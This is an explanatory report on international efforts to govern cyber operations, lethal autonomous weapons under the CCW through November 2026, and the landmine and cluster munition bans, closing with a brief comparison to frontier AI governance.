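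The Assembly adopted the convention without a vote in December 2024, and countries began signing it in Hanoi in October 2025. It needs 40 ratifications to take effect. Russia got the UN treaty it had wanted, but much of the text resembles the Budapest Convention, and the list of crimes is far shorter than Russia first proposed. Human rights groups and technology companies still object that governments could use the new treaty to demand data about dissidents, because it covers evidence of any crime punishable by at least four years in prison.

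Both sides' views on which forum to use depended on the subject. In the 2025 security talks, Russia and China argued that cybercrime belonged in the specialised negotiations. The United States and the European Union, which had opposed those negotiations, wanted the security report to cover it too, because criminals often work with governments or under their protection.

### How states have behaved

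On 27 June 2017, four days after the expert group failed, a destructive program later named NotPetya spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world. It wiped computers at the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck, and American officials put the total damage at about $10 billion. In February 2018 Britain, the United States and several allies blamed the Russian military. Russia denied responsibility. If the accusation was correct, Russia, a member of the 2015 group, had severely damaged Ukraine's banks, transport and government offices two years after agreeing to the infrastructure norm.

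In February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems on a network owned by the American company Viasat. The Ukrainian armed forces used the network, but the attack also cut off remote monitoring of about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. The European Union, Britain and the United States attributed the attack to Russia that May.

This case is harder to judge because the United States originally proposed its norms for peacetime, as Just Security reported in 2015, and armies at war may lawfully attack military communications. Anyone assessing it would have to weigh the military value of the target against the harm to civilians. That is a question of humanitarian law, one of the subjects that divided the experts in 2017.

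A third operation may not have broken the infrastructure norm. In February 2024 the United States and its closest intelligence partners said Chinese state hackers, known as Volt Typhoon, had gained access to American energy, water, transport and communications systems. They believed the hackers were preparing to disrupt these systems in a future crisis. China denied involvement. The norm covers damage and disruption, but hackers who wait inside a network have not yet caused either. The United States raised this kind of advance access in the 2025 talks, but the final report does not mention it because there was no consensus.

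These accusations all come from the United States and its allies, which have also carried out cyber operations. Journalists traced Stuxnet, a program that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges before the norms existed, to the United States and Israel. Neither government has formally admitted responsibility.

### Why blame is slow and punishment is weak

Attribution means working out who carried out an operation and holding a state responsible for it. Attackers route their traffic through other countries and often rely on criminals or volunteers whom a government can disown. The 2015 report says that tracing an attack to a country's territory may not be enough to blame its government. It also says accusations should be substantiated, but it sets no standard of proof, and no UN body has the job of judging the evidence.

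The best evidence often comes from the accuser's own spying. If the accuser publishes it, the attacker may learn how the accuser got into its systems and shut it out. This is a version of the transparency-security trade-off, except that the accuser has to give up the secrets. Governments therefore tend to publish their conclusions and some technical details, which satisfy their allies but leave other countries to decide whom to trust.

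Governments have become better at identifying who is behind cyberattacks, and now often make accusations together, but punishment has improved less. In October 2020, more than three years after NotPetya spread, American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over it and other attacks. Russia does not extradite its citizens, so the charges mainly limit where the officers can travel. The European Union has frozen the assets of a few people and units. Russia, China and the United States can each veto action by the Security Council. Stronger retaliation would risk escalation, and countries that routinely spy on one another hesitate to set a precedent that could be used against them.

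Public blame also has an uncertain effect on the accused. On the last day of the July 2026 plenary, a Russian delegate called an Italian statement about attacks on Ukraine baseless and political. According to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), Ukraine's delegate replied that governments use public attribution and sanctions to protest jointly against behaviour that threatens everyone's security.

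### Do norms without penalties matter?

Sceptics argue that the norms change little. *The UN GGE is dead*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, argues that rules must be binding and violations punished, and finds that the UN process achieved neither. The operations above support this view. So does Meyer (2026), a former Canadian disarmament ambassador, who judges in *Global Cyber Security* that technology and great-power rivalry have outpaced the effort to write norms.

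But a treaty would not necessarily have worked better. The Soviet Union violated a binding ban on biological weapons for about seventeen years. Violations of a binding cyber rule would also be hard to prove and punish unless the rule came with some way to investigate them, and the governments asking for a treaty have been among the most suspicious of attempts to attribute cyberattacks.

Defenders of the norms point to more modest benefits. When the European Union blamed Russia for the Viasat attack, it could say that Moscow had violated expectations that every UN member, including Russia, had helped to set. Small countries have had reason to develop their own positions on international law, and many now take part in talks that 15 or 25 governments once held in private. Since May 2024, states have also had a global directory of officials to contact in an emergency, which could prevent a misunderstanding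 even between governments that distrust each other. EU Cyber Direct says the directory still has to be turned into a working crisis tool.

In 2025 Russia and Iran opposed linking the use of commercial spyware to the UN framework because the link might make voluntary norms look legally binding. Their opposition is some indirect evidence that the norms have influence, since governments do not usually spend negotiating time weakening text that they expect everyone to ignore.

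It is much harder to show that the norms have prevented an attack. States may have held back from worse operations because they feared retaliation, wanted to keep their access secret, or depended on the same networks as their targets. There is good evidence that the norms help governments explain an accusation, but only weak evidence that they restrain a government determined to attack.

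## Autonomous weapons: thirteen years of talks under a consensus rule

In 2013 governments agreed to discuss autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons considered too cruel or too indiscriminate. Most of its 128 parties now want to negotiate binding rules, but decisions require consensus, and Russia and the United States have resisted every mandate to negotiate a treaty. In November 2026 the parties agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

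### A treaty made of protocols

States adopted the CCW in 1980. Its main text sets out procedures, and five protocols contain the rules on particular weapons. The protocols ban lasers designed to blind and weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect, restrict mines, booby traps and incendiary weapons, and require parties to clear explosives left after fighting. Campaigners often cite the 1995 laser protocol because states agreed to it before any army had put such lasers into regular use.

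The CCW has produced little since. Its parties have not restricted the use of any further weapon since they tightened the rules on mines in 1996, though they adopted a protocol on leftover explosives in 2003. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting, repeats the newspaper's point that the parties have passed no new law regulating weapons in 30 years, which is slightly too harsh given the 2003 protocol.

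A majority of the parties can call a conference to consider a new protocol. But the parties have long adopted protocols and nearly everything else by consensus, including agendas and the terms on which observers attend. This gives a government that objects many chances to hold up a meeting. In November 2025 the parties' annual meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, a programme that monitors disarmament talks. Delegates skipped the general debate and went straight to the final report.

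### From informal meetings to a rolling text

The 2013 mandate allowed delegates only to discuss "questions related to" autonomous weapons. They held three informal meetings between 2014 and 2016, then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in 2017. Unlike the early cyber groups of the same name, this one was open to every party.

In 2019 the parties adopted eleven guiding principles, summarised in Digital Watch's history of the group. The principles affirm that international humanitarian law (the laws of war) applies to autonomous weapons, and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them because machines cannot be held accountable. The principles do not prohibit any weapon.

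Many governments hoped that the December 2021 review conference would authorise treaty negotiations. Russia, the United States and India were among those opposed, and the conference settled for another year of expert meetings. In 2023 the parties went a little further and asked the experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging what kind of instrument it would be.

The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, responded in 2024 with what he called a rolling text, a single draft that he revised after each round of comments. Delegations then argued over sentences instead of reading out positions. The group had 30 days of formal meetings over three years to work on the draft.

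Supporters of a treaty meanwhile turned to the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority vote, and won support for three nonbinding resolutions on autonomous weapons. The first passed in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with Russia and India among the four. The second passed a year later by 166 to 3 and led to two days of consultations in New York. In November 2025, 156 states voted in committee for the third, which urged the CCW's parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups. The United States supported the first two resolutions but voted against the third.

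### What counts as autonomous

For years the parties could not agree on how to define autonomous weapons. A broad definition would include weapons that navies have used for decades, such as ship-mounted guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles. A narrow one may cover nothing that an army would want to build. In 2018, for example, China proposed limiting the term to weapons that, among other things, nobody could stop once they had started and that could learn to exceed human expectations.

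The UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) used a broader definition in its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text*. The draft covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if an operator has specified the kinds of target in advance, or if an army uses it only against objects.

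In den Bosch settled some remaining doubts on 4 September 2026 by reading out an interpretation, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. Whether a weapon is autonomous depends on its capability, he said, not its intended purpose. A drone that a pilot normally flies would therefore count if it could also find and attack targets on its own.

He also discussed how specific a human's choice of target must be for a weapon not to count as autonomous. An officer who spots a column of tanks and sends a weapon to attack it has chosen a specific group of targets. If she instead sends the weapon to look for tanks, the weapon selects which ones to hit and is therefore autonomous. The distinction is sensible in principle but may be hard to apply once the column scatters among other vehicles.

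### What human control would require

The rolling text's central demand was for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The December 2025 version listed five ways to provide it:

- Commanders operate the weapon within a responsible chain of command, and a human assesses the legal obligations.
- They limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, so that they can anticipate and control the effects.
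- The weapon cannot significantly change the terms of its own mission without human intervention, including by learning as it goes.
- Someone can switch it off in time, or it disables or destroys itself.
- It operates within a defined perimeter and only against military objects.

Under these terms an officer might send a drone to attack tanks in one valley for one hour, with a limit of three attacks and a way to call it back. Nobody would have to approve each shot. The right limits would vary with the setting, since a weapon acceptable over open sea might not be acceptable over a town.

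This flexibility helped governments with very different aims accept the idea of control. Turkey stated for the record that the phrase did not require constant human control or set any standard beyond existing law. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law and attends as an observer, wants specific limits to guide weapons designers and soldiers. Both could accept the phrase because it left that disagreement open.

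### What each side wants

The governments' positions are clearest in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting held a week after the experts finished. Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Norway asked for a mandate to negotiate. They favour a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate in August, 66 of them CCW parties.

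The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot predict. Its delegate was impatient with the idea of renewing the experts' mandate, which he called "finished, concluded, finalised and done".

Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Its delegate said that humanitarian law already applied in full, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, and that each state should decide how to keep humans in control. He added that discussing the subject in any other forum would be counterproductive.

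The United States was less blunt. It praised the experts' report and asked for the same kind of work to continue under a mandate of several years, with more sessions and subgroups on legal and technical questions. It also wanted states to voluntarily exchange information on how they apply the law. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), another summary of Guardian reporting, describes the United States as preferring to leave controls to individual states.

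China supported further rules within the CCW and a next step that everyone could accept, but did not call for a treaty. India wanted time for structured deliberation, objected to stigmatising new technology, and warned against parallel sets of rules. Israel welcomed the report on the understanding that it did not prejudge what would follow. Turkey had already said the experts' work should not become a step towards a binding instrument.

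### Does existing law suffice?

Opponents of a new treaty argue that existing humanitarian law is enough. Nobody in the talks disputes that this law governs every weapon, including those not yet invented. It requires attackers to distinguish civilians from military targets, avoid civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain, and take precautions. Using an autonomous weapon that cannot meet these requirements is already illegal, and opponents see no reason to ban one that can, especially if it aims better than a frightened soldier.

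Supporters of a treaty reply that these rules assume a person makes judgements at the time of an attack. When a commander launches a weapon that picks its own target an hour later, the law does not specify how much she must know beforehand. If the weapon then hits a bus, investigators may find that nobody intended or could have foreseen it. Supporters also point out that states wrote special rules for mines and blinding lasers, although the general law already covered both.

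National legal reviews fill only part of this gap. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful, but the United States, India, Israel and Turkey are not parties to the protocol. They may review weapons under their own policies, as the United States does, but nobody outside the government sees how strict those reviews are.

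The 2026 talks gave the treaty's supporters another argument against relying on existing law. The December draft banned the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited", as humanitarian law requires. Brazil regarded this as a restatement of existing law, yet the group could not agree to keep it. American delegates said that they wanted every legal principle stated accurately, and that states belonged to different treaties. The concern is fair, but it also means that existing law is less settled than those who favor relying on it suggest.

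### September 2026: what the experts removed

The experts began their last week on 31 August. Their chair, Robert in den Bosch, circulated a revised draft on 3 September, which he explains in the United Nations transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He had already cut a paragraph that told states not to make, acquire or transfer autonomous weapons that could not comply with humanitarian law. Some delegations had objected to the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and he feared that "should" would weaken duties that states already had, so he left the matter to future negotiations.

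Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the cut but accepted the draft. Switzerland called the draft the minimum needed to move forward and warned against further deletions. The American delegate described the remaining work as largely "a technical exercise" about how the text stated the law.

The larger cuts came in the final hours. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, relays a Washington Post investigation based on documents and three people familiar with the talks. According to the Post, American and Russian diplomats pressed for the deletions in a closed session, after the UN had switched off its cameras and civil society observers had left. Each country brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes.

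Several governments confirmed the main losses on the record a week later. The table sets the lost requirements beside those who reported their removal.

| Subject | What an earlier draft required | Who reported the removal |
|---|---|---|
| Production and transfer | No making, acquiring or transferring weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law | The chair |
| Unpredictable effects | No use if the effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Brazil, ICRC |
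| Changes during a mission | Human intervention before a weapon significantly changes its mission | Norway, France |
| Modified weapons | A legal review after significant changes to targeting functions | Ireland, France |
| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | Ireland, Panama, Cuba |
| Reliability | Predictable, reliable and traceable systems | Brazil, Ireland, Norway, Cuba |
| Human review | A person checks targets that AI has identified before an attack | Washington Post |

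The delegates did not publicly name the countries responsible. Austria blamed "a few delegations" for last-minute changes, so the claim that Washington and Moscow led the effort depends mainly on the Post's sources. Brazil said the reliability language had appeared in every earlier version, but the December 2025 draft expresses the idea in different words. Ireland made the narrower and safer claim that the language was in the chair's text of 5 June 2026.

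The group adopted the remaining text by consensus, officially on Friday 4 September, although Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report, places the agreement on Saturday. In den Bosch had asked delegates to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline.

The surviving text still gave the parties their first common description of autonomous weapons. They also agreed that complying with the law requires "control and human judgment", that states should reduce bias in these systems, and that humans cannot transfer responsibility to machines. The United States, which helped to shorten the text, called the description and the language on human judgment the text's two main advances.

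American policy was changing at the same time. According to the Post, President Trump had ordered the Pentagon in June to update its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. Parts of that directive resembled the passages removed in Geneva. The government had not published a new version by late September. American negotiators may therefore have been avoiding international commitments that their own military was about to reconsider, though this is only an inference from the timing.

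### November 2026: from "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Fifty states, including Ireland, Brazil, France and Germany, had called on 22 October for a strict negotiating mandate. An Irish-led plan would have given negotiators 25 days over three sessions in 2027, with a draft protocol due at that year's annual meeting. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to finish a treaty within a year.

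Russia held up the first day with a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The important bargaining then took place behind closed doors. The most detailed account is Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). It appears in a newsletter from Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so its judgements are partisan, but it quotes the successive drafts.

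By Thursday evening, delegates had put square brackets, which mark disputed text, around the main parts of a plan for a binding protocol by 2028. One alternative would have replaced "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". On Friday the plan's supporters began to make concessions. They first replaced the "protocol" with an instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and then dropped the presumption.

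Under the draft at about two on Saturday morning, states were to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". The draft no longer provided for a treaty. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. The conference ended shortly before five.

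Under the final mandate, states are to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. The new verb does not by itself rule out a treaty, since the General Assembly also used it in its 2019 mandate for the UN cybercrime convention. But that mandate specified a convention, and states could vote if consensus failed. The CCW mandate specifies only "an instrument", and any party can object to making it binding.

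Officials welcomed the result, while campaigners saw it as two more years of delay. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had presided, called it a significant step forward in a statement reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a significant achievement but conceded that the glass might be half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

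This mandate goes somewhat further than earlier ones. Delegates could discuss questions in 2013 and formulate elements of an instrument in 2023, and now they may write one. But in 2023 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, urged states to conclude a binding agreement by 2026, and at the end of 2026 they had not agreed to start negotiating one.

### The talks and the battlefield

When the talks began, autonomous weapons that search for targets on a battlefield were mostly a future concern. In March 2021 a UN panel reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had attacked retreating fighters in Libya the year before. The panel said the drones could attack without a data link to an operator, but it did not establish that they had chosen targets on their own. Nine months later, the review conference failed to authorise negotiations.

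Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine followed in February 2022. Jamming there often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, so both armies have a strong reason to add software that can finish an attack alone. In the simplest version, the pilot picks a vehicle and the software keeps the drone on course for it. That drone may fall outside the experts' definition, because a human chose the target. If an update lets the drone pick a different vehicle when it loses the first, the definition may apply.

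*Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2026), a briefing from the Finnish research institute FIIA, describes Ukraine and Gaza as testing grounds that are helping to normalise automated warfare. Press reports often group autonomous weapons with software that only recommends targets for people to approve, so the evidence needs careful reading. Activists told the Associated Press in November 2026 that armies had, in select cases, used drones able to strike independently, but not yet widely. States still have some time to set rules before these weapons become routine, though much less than they had in 2013.

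Use in war also changes what governments would have to give up. In 1995 they banned blinding lasers, which their armies could do without. Under a ban on autonomous weapons, an army that relies on autonomous guidance to get past jamming would lose something it uses every day.

### Why software-based autonomy is hard to verify

A drone that asks a pilot for permission to fire may look identical to one that does not, and the difference can be a single setting. Soldiers can load new software in minutes, so an inspector who examined a drone one day would learn little about how it would operate the next. Counting missiles was easier because a government could not build more overnight.

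A weapon that can search for hours with no radio link is probably choosing targets without a pilot. But a working radio does not prove that anyone used it, and wreckage may not show who or what made the final decision. The best evidence would be a log of what the weapon detected, what it recommended and what its operator approved, but the attacker would hold that log and could alter or withhold it. This is one reason the removal of the word "traceable" in September mattered.

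Inspectors could learn more from the source code and training data, but a rival could also use them to learn how to fool the weapon. Turkey told the expert group that its report should not require states to share source code or training data. The transparency-security trade-off is acute here because camouflage that deceives one drone may deceive thousands with the same software.

Under the rolling text, states would review their own weapons, investigate possible violations and exchange information voluntarily, subject to security and commercial secrecy. The text never proposed international inspectors, and delegates never reached a dispute over inspections, so verification cannot be the immediate reason the talks stalled. But a government has less reason to accept limits if it expects its rivals to cheat undetected, so the difficulty of verification probably strengthened the resistance. States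 could still agree on rules for conduct without inspectors, as they have for most of the law of war.

### Did the consensus rule cause the stall?

The November drafts give critics of the consensus rule a strong case. Ziegler reproduces a Swiss report that nearly 100 countries had supported negotiations on a binding ban. If all of them were CCW parties, they made up more than two-thirds of the 128 parties, which is usually enough to adopt a treaty text. Under the consensus rule, they had to keep weakening the mandate until Russia accepted it. Russia could refuse without offering an attractive alternative, because failure mainly hurt those who wanted a treaty.

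Support was not always so broad. In August, campaigners had counted 66 supporting parties, just over half the membership and well short of the 86 needed for two-thirds. A voting rule would probably have helped in November 2026, but it is less certain that one would have produced a treaty in 2016 or 2021.

The usual reply is that a treaty adopted by vote would not have bound the states that matter most. Singapore's delegate said in September that a treaty would hardly be effective if the countries most able to develop and use autonomous weapons stayed out. Russia, the United States, Israel or Turkey could have lost a vote in Geneva and kept building drones. On this view, the consensus rule only exposed a disagreement that would have existed in any forum. The rule also had a benefit, because all these governments consented to the definition adopted in September.

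This reply is right about the major powers, but a treaty could matter without them. Many other countries buy, build or export drones, and a treaty could change what they do. It could also give their courts and parliaments a standard for judging their own armies. Supporters hope it would eventually put pressure on non-members too, as they believe the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions have done. How far those treaties restrained non-members is an empirical question, and autonomous weapons may be harder to stigmatise because their harm is less distinctive than that of a buried mine.

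A treaty without the major powers might still lead them to stop engaging with the talks and regard the rules as an agreement among their critics. South Korea and South Africa, which do not share Russia's position, both warned in September against splitting the work between forums. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026) adds that a "ban or bust" debate can hide points on which states already agree.

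The majority therefore has no treaty of its own because of the consensus rule, though military interests would probably have kept the major powers out of one anyway. The rule may also have let those powers concede less than they otherwise would have. In September the United States and Russia could accept a definition and a general requirement for human judgement while removing the details that might have limited their weapons. If the majority had been able to proceed without them, the two countries would have had more reason to bargain over those details. Under the new mandate, their incentives will stay the same until 2028 unless enough governments decide to negotiate elsewhere.

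## Landmines and cluster munitions: what happened when states left the blocked forum

Governments that could not get a strong treaty under the CCW have twice written one elsewhere. The Ottawa treaty of 1997 bans antipersonnel landmines, which explode when someone steps on or touches them. The Oslo treaty of 2008 bans cluster munitions, which are bombs, rockets and shells that scatter smaller explosives over a wide area. Members have since destroyed more than 55 million mines and about 1.5 million cluster munitions. But China, Russia and the United States never joined either treaty. Lithuania left the Oslo treaty in March 2025, and by February 2026 Lithuania and four other countries near Russia had left the Ottawa treaty.

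### A landmine ban in fourteen months

By the mid-1990s, mines from wars in Afghanistan, Angola and Cambodia were maiming civilians. The Red Cross, several UN agencies and a coalition called the International Campaign to Ban Landmines wanted a total ban. In 1996 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed only to tighten an existing protocol. Armies could still lay mines by hand if metal detectors could find them and they either self-destructed or lay in marked, monitored fields.

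That October, 75 states met in Ottawa to plan a full ban. As Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) recounts, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, ended the meeting by challenging them to return and sign a treaty before the end of 1997. Canada and a core group of about ten other governments, including Austria, Mexico, Norway and South Africa, led the effort. The states held four preparatory conferences, then finished negotiating in Oslo in less than three weeks. More than 120 states signed in December 1997, fourteen months after Axworthy's speech.

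The organisers let a government take full part in the Oslo negotiations only if it had first signed a declaration committing it to conclude a treaty that year. Other governments could only observe. Changes to the draft needed a two-thirds majority. The United States asked for an exception for its mines in Korea, looser definitions, and terms that would have delayed the treaty's start. It did not get them and did not sign. Under a consensus rule, it could have held up the treaty until the others gave way.

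Campaigners were the first to present mines as a humanitarian problem and call for a worldwide ban. Survivors and military veterans lobbied delegates during the talks and won provisions on helping victims. One American negotiator complained that campaigners had virtually equal status with governments and called the result "a free for all". The campaign and its coordinator, Jody Williams, won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1997.

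### Oslo repeats the method

Efforts to restrict cluster munitions followed a similar course. Many submunitions fail to explode when they land and can kill people years later, as mines do. The CCW's 2003 protocol on leftover explosives did not restrict cluster munitions. At a CCW conference in 2006, months after Israel used cluster munitions widely in Lebanon, several parties blocked a proposal to negotiate a protocol on these weapons. Norway announced on the last day of the conference that it would start its own talks.

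In February 2007, 46 states meeting in Oslo set the end of 2008 as the deadline for a ban on cluster munitions. A core group of Norway, Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Peru wrote the drafts itself and revised them after each conference. It avoided the UN practice of printing every rival wording in square brackets, which keeps the weakest options under consideration. In May 2008, 107 states adopted the treaty in Dublin.

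The negotiators also defined cluster munitions to exclude certain advanced weapons with few submunitions, such as a German shell and a French-Swedish one (*U.S. Efforts Supporting New CCW Protocol on Cluster Munitions Fail*, 2012). This probably made the ban easier for countries with advanced arms industries to accept, though American officials later cited it as evidence that the ban was less complete than its supporters suggested.

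Human Rights Watch attributes both treaties to a shared purpose, majority voting, short deadlines and wide participation. Neither negotiation needed a vote on the final text, although the possibility of one may have encouraged compromise. The entry pledge probably mattered at least as much as the voting rule, because it kept determined opponents from shaping the text. It also helps explain why several of the states with the largest arsenals stayed out. Even so, the members included countries with something to lose, such as Britain, France, Germany and the Netherlands, which had all used, made or stockpiled cluster munitions.

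### The weaker protocol that failed in 2011

The Oslo talks prompted the major producers to seek a treaty of their own. Article 36, a British disarmament group, says in its briefing *Cluster munitions and the CCW* that the United States had opposed negotiations in the CCW but changed its position in 2007 in response to Norway's initiative. In 2008 the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and Finland backed a protocol that would have allowed countries to use all their existing cluster munitions for up to 20 years, Human Rights Watch (2008) reported. Negotiations on the protocol failed less than three weeks before the Oslo treaty opened for signature.

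A more demanding draft reached the CCW's review conference in November 2011. According to Arms Control Today's *Cluster Munitions Protocol Fails*, it would have required countries to give up cluster munitions made before 1980 and accept restrictions on newer ones. Countries could have put off meeting the safety standards for newer weapons for 12 years after ratifying.

American officials said the 1980 rule alone would prohibit the use of more than two million weapons in their stockpile. They called the protocol the only chance of binding the major users and producers. Russia, China, India, Israel and South Korea gave it at least tacit support, although India had reservations. Norway, Austria and Mexico led the opposition, objecting that the draft would approve newer weapons that the Oslo treaty had already banned. A diplomat from an Oslo member doubted that anyone still intended to use the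 older weapons.

More than 50 of the CCW's 114 parties opposed the text on the last day. Supporters of a ban had left the CCW in 2006 because its consensus rule let a few countries block them, and they now used that rule to block the major powers. *Cluster Bombs* (2011), a statement by Human Rights Watch, one of the groups that fought the protocol, explains the fear that governments would set a precedent by adopting, for the first time, a weaker agreement on a subject that a stronger treaty already covered.

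Some Oslo members were open to a second agreement. Australia and Germany were willing to work with the draft. According to a record from Ireland's parliament (Oireachtas, 2012), the Irish government saw value in binding countries that could not yet join the Oslo treaty, provided the new rules were compatible with it.

Supporters of the ban lost something by refusing the binding protocol, which might have kept the oldest weapons out of use. The United States said it would keep following its own policy of not using cluster munitions with a failure rate above 1% after 2018, but the Pentagon dropped that deadline in 2017. However, the protocol's 12-year delay would have allowed many newer weapons to stay in service into the 2020s, so the supporters gave up less than the American figures suggest.

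### What the two treaties achieved

| | Landmines (Ottawa) | Cluster munitions (Oslo) |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | March 1999 | August 2010 |
| Parties in late 2026 | 162 | 112 |
| Time allowed to destroy stockpiles | 4 years | 8 years |
| Destroyed by members | More than 55 million mines | 1.49 million munitions, containing 179 million submunitions |
| Recorded casualties in 2025 | 6,929, including those from other leftover explosives | 1,063 |
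| Withdrawals | Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland | Lithuania |

The destroyed stockpiles are the strongest evidence that the treaties changed what governments did. In December 2023, Peru destroyed the last declared stock held by an Oslo member. Human Rights Watch (2026) finds no confirmed use of cluster munitions by any party since 2008. Compliance with the landmine treaty is less complete. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025), from the campaign's annual survey, reports that Greece and Ukraine still held stocks more than fifteen years after their deadlines. Thailand has also accused Cambodia, another party, of laying new mines on their border, which Cambodia denies.

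Recorded deaths and injuries from mines and other leftover explosives fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to under 4,000 in 2013, but then rose again, and the total for 2025 was the highest in five years. Myanmar and Syria, which never joined the landmine treaty, accounted for half of that total, according to figures in ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). In Myanmar both the army and its opponents are laying mines, and in Syria casualties rose as people returned home after the war. Homemade mines, many laid by armed groups that no treaty binds, caused more casualties in 2024 than any other type.

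Cluster munition casualties rose more sharply, and in 2025 were almost 240% higher than the year before, according to MAG, a mine-clearance charity. Mines Action Canada (2026) attributes 946 of the 1,063 casualties to new attacks and counts at least 927 in Ukraine. Neither Russia nor Ukraine belongs to the Oslo treaty, and both have used the weapons in the war. The figures show how much harm a few non-members can do, but they are not evidence that members are breaking the ban.

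### Did stigma restrain the major powers?

Some evidence suggests that in peacetime, stigma restrained even governments that had refused to join. Human Rights Watch (2024) credits the landmine treaty with a drop in production and a virtual end to transfers between countries. The United States had stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in 1992, before the treaty existed, so some of that restraint had other causes. By late 2025 the Landmine Monitor listed 12 countries that still made mines or had not ruled it out, including China, India and Russia but not the United States.

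The war in Ukraine has severely tested that restraint. Russia has laid mines extensively there since 2022 and fired both old and newly developed cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch (2025) reported that the United States announced at least seven transfers of cluster munitions to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024, and two transfers of antipersonnel mines in late 2024. In 2026 both the United States and Turkey disclosed plans to send Ukraine more cluster munitions. Stigma seems to have worked best on governments that had little immediate need for the weapons.

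### Why countries near Russia left

On 6 March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster munitions treaty. Its officials argued that a country preparing to defend itself against Russia should not rule out weapons that Russia was using in Ukraine. At least 47 countries condemned the decision. Estonia, Finland, Latvia and Poland did not face this choice because they had never joined the treaty.

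All five countries then left the landmine treaty, and their exits took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. They cited the "security situation in our region". The Star's *Landmine casualties hit 4-year high, driven by conflicts in Syria, Myanmar* (2025) describes this as growing military threats from Russia.

The withdrawing governments base their case on reciprocity. They had given up mines while Russia kept its own, which seemed a small sacrifice when a Russian invasion looked unlikely. Opponents of the withdrawals reply that mines laid to stop an army will also endanger the country's own farmers and returning refugees. Both claims can be true, but the governments judged invasion to be the greater danger.

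A country can lawfully withdraw on six months' notice, as it could under the ABM Treaty, but if it is at war when the six months end, it remains bound until the war is over. Ukraine therefore could not leave. After announcing a withdrawal in June 2025, it told the UN that it was suspending the treaty instead, which the treaty does not allow. The wartime rule was meant to stop governments from abandoning the ban when they were most tempted to use mines. It may also have encouraged Russia's other neighbours to leave while they were still at peace.

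The treaties have survived. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga recently joined the landmine ban, and Vanuatu joined the cluster munitions ban in September 2025. Clearance teams destroyed 115,000 antipersonnel mines in 2025, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026). A Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026) paper for the September 2026 review conference in Laos acknowledges the withdrawal and the new transfers and calls for a "proactive and principled response". But the countries that left are among those most likely to face a war in which they would want these weapons, and their departure weakens the claim that states will keep to the bans when threatened.

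### Does the method suit AI?

Autonomous weapons fit this model most closely. Many armies buy or could build them, and each could give up some types, such as those that target people, without waiting for Russia. In 2022 Human Rights Watch urged governments to negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as states had done for landmines and cluster munitions. In November 2026 governments accepted another CCW mandate instead. Members threatened by a heavily armed non-member might later leave such a treaty, as several of Russia's neighbours left the landmine treaty.

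This approach suits frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, much less well. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build these models. If a hundred other countries banned them, most would be giving up something they could not make anyway. Each new member of the landmine treaty did some good, because every stockpile destroyed left fewer mines to lay.

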